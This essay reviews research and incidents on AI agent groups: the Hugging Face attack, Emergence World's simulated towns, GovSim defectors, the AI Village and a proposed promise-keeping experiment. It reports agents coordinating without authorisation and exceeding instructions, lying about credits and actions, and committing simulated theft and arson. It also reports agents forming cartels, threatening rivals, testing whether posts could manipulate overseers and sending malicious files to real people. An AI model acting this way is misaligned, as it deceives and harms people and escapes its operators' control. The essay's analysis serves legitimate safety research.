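When the attack on Hugging Face began, 533 agents were already in contact with each other, and more than 90% of them quickly joined it. Some agents knew that the attack was outside their instructions but continued because others were doing it. This looks like conformity, although copies of one model might also have made the same choice independently.

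In one of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, while facts known only to individual agents favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups running the other models. Some agents may have gone along with the majority, while others may never have mentioned what only they knew.

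Agents can also be slow to realise that another agent is misleading them. In a different test, a Claude agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The agent was not warned about this, but could catch the lies by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Agents might treat orders more cautiously than the false information used in this test.

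Some of the OpenAI agents left when they realised what the others were doing. Another asked the group for permission to take a step it considered ethically doubtful, and dropped the plan when one agent refused. Deference can therefore restrain agents as well as lead them into trouble, depending on who answers first.

### Imitating human solidarity

The agents may also have learned to sacrifice themselves from human writing, which has many soldiers, strikers and shipwrecked sailors who risk themselves for their companions. A reader of *Self sacrifice in an AI agent swarm is individually rational* suggested that models learn self-sacrificing characters from such texts and that later training favours these characters. *When models identify as a swarm* adds that the agents may have picked up a group identity from each other's messages. The OpenAI agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective".

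If this is right, an agent that sees the others as comrades should take more risks for them than one that sees them as rivals, even if the payoffs are the same.

One exchange shows how hard it is to separate the explanations. An agent had promised to run a risky experiment but asked for two more hours to work on its own test. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that it had already spoiled its own chances and that the results could save hundreds of others. The first agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away its remaining budget, but decided that "continuity and fairness" favoured going ahead.

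The agent may have acted this way because it calculated the group's benefit, obeyed an organiser, gave in to pressure or had a human sense of obligation. Its words fit the last explanation best, but a model can write about fairness while acting for another reason.

Serious unauthorised communication increased during OpenAI's training, which suggests that imitation of people isn't the only cause, since the model had learned from human writing before that training began. But training could have strengthened a habit that the model first picked up from people. Anderson reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents also coordinating without permission across separate test runs, though less dramatically. Such coordination therefore doesn't require methods that only OpenAI uses. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is unconfirmed.

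### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by varying who asks for help and how much the help would benefit the group. The table gives rough predictions for an agent with a real chance of passing its own test.

| Situation | Trained on group reward | Obedient | Agreeable under pressure | Imitating human solidarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody asks, but a risk would greatly help the others | Takes the risk | Does not | Does not | Takes it if the others seem like comrades |
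| One agent orders a risk that would help nobody | Refuses | Takes the risk | Probably refuses | Probably refuses |
| Many agents plead for a risk that would help nobody | Refuses | Takes it if the pleas read as orders | Gives in | May give in out of loyalty |
| The prompt calls the others rivals, but payoffs stay the same | Helps as before | Obeys as before | Gives in as before | Helps less |

The July incident was not a controlled experiment. Agents usually received orders, pressure and arguments about the common good together, and many thought they had already failed. Several explanations could also be true at once. For example, training on group reward may have strengthened a habit that began as imitation.

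Some of the best evidence may be hard to obtain. OpenAI has withdrawn the internal model behind the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not run new tests on it. They also did not investigate how the behaviour arose during training. OpenAI could settle part of the question by disclosing whether it rewarded agents for each other's results.

OpenAI plans to train its agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. That should help if the main problem was obedience or pressure. It would help less with agents that volunteer because they think the group will benefit.

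Too much distrust would also cause problems. In Anthropic's group decisions, the right answer often depended on believing one agent that disagreed with the rest. Anderson warns that agents trained to compete, or to resist exploitation, might become more aggressive. After Anthropic trained a Claude model on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market. Anderson reports that this behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

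## What the experiments can and cannot show about AI agents in use

A test shows what particular agents did with a particular prompt, set of partners and range of options. Anyone who concludes from it that AI agents are cooperative or treacherous is assuming that they would act the same way with real stakes, other instructions and other partners, and that the next model would too. A widely reported simulation from 2026 shows how unreliable these assumptions can be.

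### Crime in a simulated town

In September 2026, Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* brought the simulation to a wide audience and raised the question of whether agents would behave the same way in the real world. In the original report, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI describe five identical virtual towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. Four of the towns each used a different model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models. Each agent had a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for moving around, talking, voting and trading.

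Each agent's energy constantly ran down, and an agent died if its energy reached zero. Recharging took credits. Each agent started with three credits and could get more by stealing them or if the other agents voted to give it a grant. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed false claims of having no credits |
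|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture | 352 | 3 | 7 |

The crime totals come from Emergence AI's company blog post, *EMERGENCE WORLD*. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues' breakdown by agent adds up to only 237 crimes. Grok's total is lower than Gemini's because the Grok town lasted only about four days. Both towns averaged about 46 crimes a day.

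These results don't fit well with the idea that agents turned to crime to survive. Gemini's agents committed the most crimes and all survived, but Claude's agents also survived and committed none. GPT-5-mini's agents died within a week because they neglected to look after themselves. In the case behind the reports of self-destruction, an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which is hard to see as an attempt to survive. Every town started with the same resources, so the study can't show that scarcity caused any of the crime.

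Whether Claude was the safest model depends on what one counts, because its agents had the best record on crime but the worst on honesty. An agent would tell several others that it had no credits and was about to shut down, although the town's ledger showed that it had some. The same lie told to five agents counts as five claims, so there were probably no more than about six such episodes.

### Motives supplied by the prompt

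As IFLScience pointed out, the researchers offered these crimes to the agents as tools, so the agents did not have to invent them. The prompt also gave agents reasons to use them. Each agent had a need for "influence", which it could restore by writing a good blog post or by asserting "social dominance" through punching and intimidation, although the prompt also described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role was to "manufacture productive conflict", including through physical confrontations. The arson tool was for a character "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos".

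The crime totals are therefore weak evidence of how often these models would harm each other without such encouragement. The comparison between models is more informative, because every town had the same prompts and tools. Some models acted on the encouragement hundreds of times, while Claude's agents never did in their own town. The published figures come from one run per town, but Akkil and colleagues report the same general pattern in repeat runs.

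The researchers conclude that safety depends on the whole system, including an agent's companions and surroundings, and that developers should test models in the kinds of mixed groups they will work in. They present their results as illustrations, not as causal claims or a ranking of models. In its blog post, the company goes further and argues that neural networks alone offer no reliable way to constrain such agents and that future systems need formally verified safety limits. The study did not compare agents with and without such limits, so it does not test that conclusion.

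In a newsletter article also called *Emergence World*, aigovernancelead praises the study for its public replays and for isolating the effect of the model, but notes that the groups were small and the tools and incentives were engineered. Other coverage was quick to apply the results to real workplaces. Angelo's Fortune article *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) calls them a cautionary tale for companies that are giving agents more autonomy. The OECD database entry *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), which is AI-generated and does not represent the organisation's official views, also links the simulated crimes to the risks of deploying agents.

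### Stakes that exist only in words

People can feel that they are hungry, whereas an agent in the simulated town knew it was short of energy because its prompt gave a percentage and warned, in capital letters, that it would die at zero. GPT-5-mini's agents received that warning and died anyway. They may have planned badly, or the warning may have had little effect on them, so their low crime rate is poor evidence of restraint.

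Agents can also react too strongly to words. In *Survival at Any Cost*, an agent became alarmed about its power supply even though it had more than enough to finish the game. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by rationing something that agents actually use, such as computing time.

An agent may also treat the situation as a game. Emergence AI reports that some agents recognised that other "worlds" existed and tried to interact with them. Mira began testing whether its public posts could manipulate the humans running the experiment. An agent that regards arson as part of a story might burn down a virtual library but never delete a colleague's files. If it suspects it is being tested, it might instead behave better than usual. Researchers can't simply correct for the error, because it could go in either direction.

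The rules of a game can create suspicion by themselves. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents from several companies pursue shared goals. In one game, each agent secretly rolled a virtual die every day, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur who had to sneak a reference to an egg into the group's code. Some saboteurs gave themselves away in the group chat, and others were so inclined to help that they could barely carry out the sabotage.

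The innocent agents became suspicious too. A DeepSeek agent decided that GPT-5's badly indented code contained a secret message about eggs, and the group voted GPT-5 out. The rules had told the DeepSeek agent to expect a saboteur, so this does not show that DeepSeek's model is suspicious by nature. But a company that warned its agents about a possible intruder might make them suspicious in the same way.

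### Scripted defectors

Researchers sometimes make an agent behave badly to study the consequences. Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Subtle Art of Defection*, using GovSim, where four agents share a renewable resource such as a fishery. One of the four followed a plan for one of six kinds of uncooperative behaviour, including greed, lying, threats and panic buying.

Before each game, a language model wrote several plans. The system rejected plans that did not fit the chosen behaviour and scored the rest partly on how persuasive and hard to detect they would be. Each round, it told the uncooperative agent what to say and how much to take, and it revised the plan as the conversation developed. Human judges found that the agents displayed the intended behaviour 96.7% of the time. That figure measures how well this process produced the chosen behaviour, so it does not show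 how often a model would choose to defect.

The table shows how many of the 12 rounds the resource lasted on average.

| Model | No scripted defector | One scripted defector |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column shows how vulnerable a group is to one bad member. The middle column is better evidence of how the models behave when nobody tells them to defect, though it can't separate greed from poor planning. According to the abstract, cooperative agents kept the system perfectly stable, but only the two GPT models did. Mistral-7B's groups exhausted the resource in the first round even without a saboteur.

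The amount of damage is also a poor measure of how treacherous an agent was. Groups lasted longer with a liar than with an agent that was simply greedy. A researcher who measured only how long the resource lasted would rate lying as the milder problem, although lying is closer to betrayal.

### Trust or similarity

In self-play, where copies of one model interact, similarity between the agents can look like trust. In Claude's simulated town, 98% of votes were in favour of the proposal, but ten copies of a model might agree that often because they respond in similar ways. In the mixed town, only about 55% of votes were in favour.

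The mixed town also makes it possible to compare how each model behaved among copies of itself and among other models. The figures are crimes as a percentage of all its agents' actions.

| Model | Among copies | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues think Grok's agents improved because most of the agents around them behaved well, but they also say Claude's agents in the same town lived among a majority that behaved badly. In fact, two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown.

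Grok's agents may have behaved better in the mixed town partly because they had different roles there. In Grok's own town, the conflict mediator and the resource strategist were both fighting within hours, but in the mixed town Gemini's agents had those roles. The roles don't explain everything, since Gemini's conflict mediator committed only three crimes. But researchers can't tell how much of the change came from living among other models' agents unless they rotate the roles among the models.

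Claude's small increase comes from one agent, Kade. On the tenth day, Kade threatened one of the Gemini agents once and stole from it twice, after that agent had burned down Kade's home and, twice, the library. This looks more like retaliation than a norm learned from peers, because Kade targeted only the agent that had wronged it. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn bad norms from their peers. Akkil gives this idea broader support in Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026), saying that crimes tended to set off further crimes, much as an agent that received a hug tended to hug others within the next hour.

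### Time, memory and wording

A shorter test would have missed Kade's crimes, but it could also make agents look worse than they are. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agents, describes a simulation in which agents at first competed as if the situation were zero-sum, then gradually learned to cooperate and formed a social contract.

Over longer periods, researchers are also testing an agent's memory. Agents in the AI Village summarise their experiences after every 40 actions, and the summaries can lose important details. In one project, the agents offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking eligibility for benefits, and the charity politely declined. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful. By the end of the project, they were telling people that the charity's teams were using it to check more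 than 100 million people. An agent that repeated this claim might have been careless without intending to deceive anyone. An agent could also break a promise unintentionally if its summary left the promise out.

Small changes in wording can also affect results. Zhang and colleagues report that context affects some models' strategic choices more than others', and Bin Tareaf found that reversing the order of two options could transform a model's behaviour. A result that depends on one phrasing of the prompt is weak evidence about the model. Researchers can use several phrasings, as Anthropic did when it compared a prompt that told agents to form teams with one that also prescribed which types of team.

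Even a careful result may not apply to stronger or newer models. Emergence AI chose cheaper models because the simulation used so much computing power, so its results may not apply to the same companies' best models. By the time Live Science covered the study in September, Anthropic had already tested successors to Sonnet 4.6 that resolved conflicts quite differently. Emergence AI has published its prompts and logs, so others can repeat the simulation with newer models, though perhaps not with the original ones once companies withdraw them.

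### What incidents cannot show

Observing agents in real use avoids some of these problems but makes causes much harder to identify. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, had several possible explanations. By contrast, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied only the supply, so they could trace the depletion of a shared reserve to a shortage.

Agents in use also act on prompts. A company that tells a purchasing agent to get the lowest price gives it a motive, just as a researcher does with a prompt in an experiment. A test is artificial when researchers give agents instructions that no real operator would, such as to restore their influence by punching people, but not merely because they tell agents to seek profit.

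Scientific American describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which the agents' actions had effects outside the test. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards. Some agents sent malicious files to real people. A few of the prompts contained mistakes, but in some runs agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended. An agent with a broad instruction and access to the outside world can cause such harm without having a goal of its own.

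Operators are unlikely to stop giving agents broad goals. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) notes that the persistence that can lead agents to use unauthorised methods also helps them make discoveries. Claude tried 650 failed ideas before making a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem.

### A test of broken promises

A more informative experiment could give two agents an eight-hour job each on the same computer. Both agree to share the available time equally. Software then picks one at random to go first and lets it choose whether to run longer than agreed. Each hour of useful work earns a point, and running over also spoils an hour of the partner's work.

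The researchers would vary four things:

- **Supply:** the computer has 16 free hours, enough for both jobs, or only 10.
- **Payoff rule:** the agent's goal is to maximise its own points, to maximise the pair's total or to finish ahead of its partner.
- **Partner:** the other agent is a copy or runs on a different company's model.
- **Training reward:** developers previously trained the model on individual reward or on group reward.

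With ten hours available, an agent that runs for eight hours instead of five earns three more points, and its partner earns one instead of five. With 16 hours available, an agent has no use for more than its agreed eight, but it can still get ahead by using up its partner's time. An agent that responds only to its payoff would therefore behave as follows:

| Agent's goal | 16 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|
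| Its own points | Nothing to gain by breaking the agreement | Breaks it to gain 3 points |
| The pair's total | Keeps it, since breaking it loses at least 2 points | Keeps it, since breaking it loses at least 1 point |
| Finishing ahead | Breaks it to turn a tie into a win | Breaks it to turn a tie into a win |

The most direct test of the agent claim is the 16-hour case where the agent's only goal is its own points. If agents often broke the agreement there, self-interest could not explain it, and fear could not either, because the partner cannot strike first or retaliate. More likely explanations would be carelessness or a habit of rivalry learned from human writing.

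Another comparison would test whether training on group reward creates a lasting habit. If it does, agents with that training should break fewer agreements than agents without it, even when their instructions reward them for finishing ahead. If agents keep promises to copies of themselves but not to other models, testing them only with copies makes them look more trustworthy than they are. Telling only half the agents who their partner is would show whether agents knowingly favour copies.

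Software should record the agreement and the hours used, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In the simulated world, one agent's payment of a credit failed, and two seconds later the agent said it had sent the credit. Akkil and colleagues counted this as deception, but it might have been a mistake. Asking each agent to restate the agreement just before it starts work would help distinguish forgetting from betrayal.

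The four variables give 24 combinations, so 20 runs of each would give 240 runs at each level of supply. If agents broke 10% of agreements when time was plentiful and 20% when it was short, the experiment would have about an 87% chance of detecting the difference. The case in which agents have nothing to gain needs more runs. If no agent broke an agreement in its 80 runs, the true rate could still be as high as almost 4%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 such runs.

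The jobs should be real, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests, so that the stakes do not exist only in the prompt. Each combination should use several phrasings of the instructions. Outside researchers can't retrain companies' private models, so they would have to train two versions of a model with publicly available weights, changing only the reward. The results might not hold for private models, but their developers could run the same comparison and repeat it for each new version they release.
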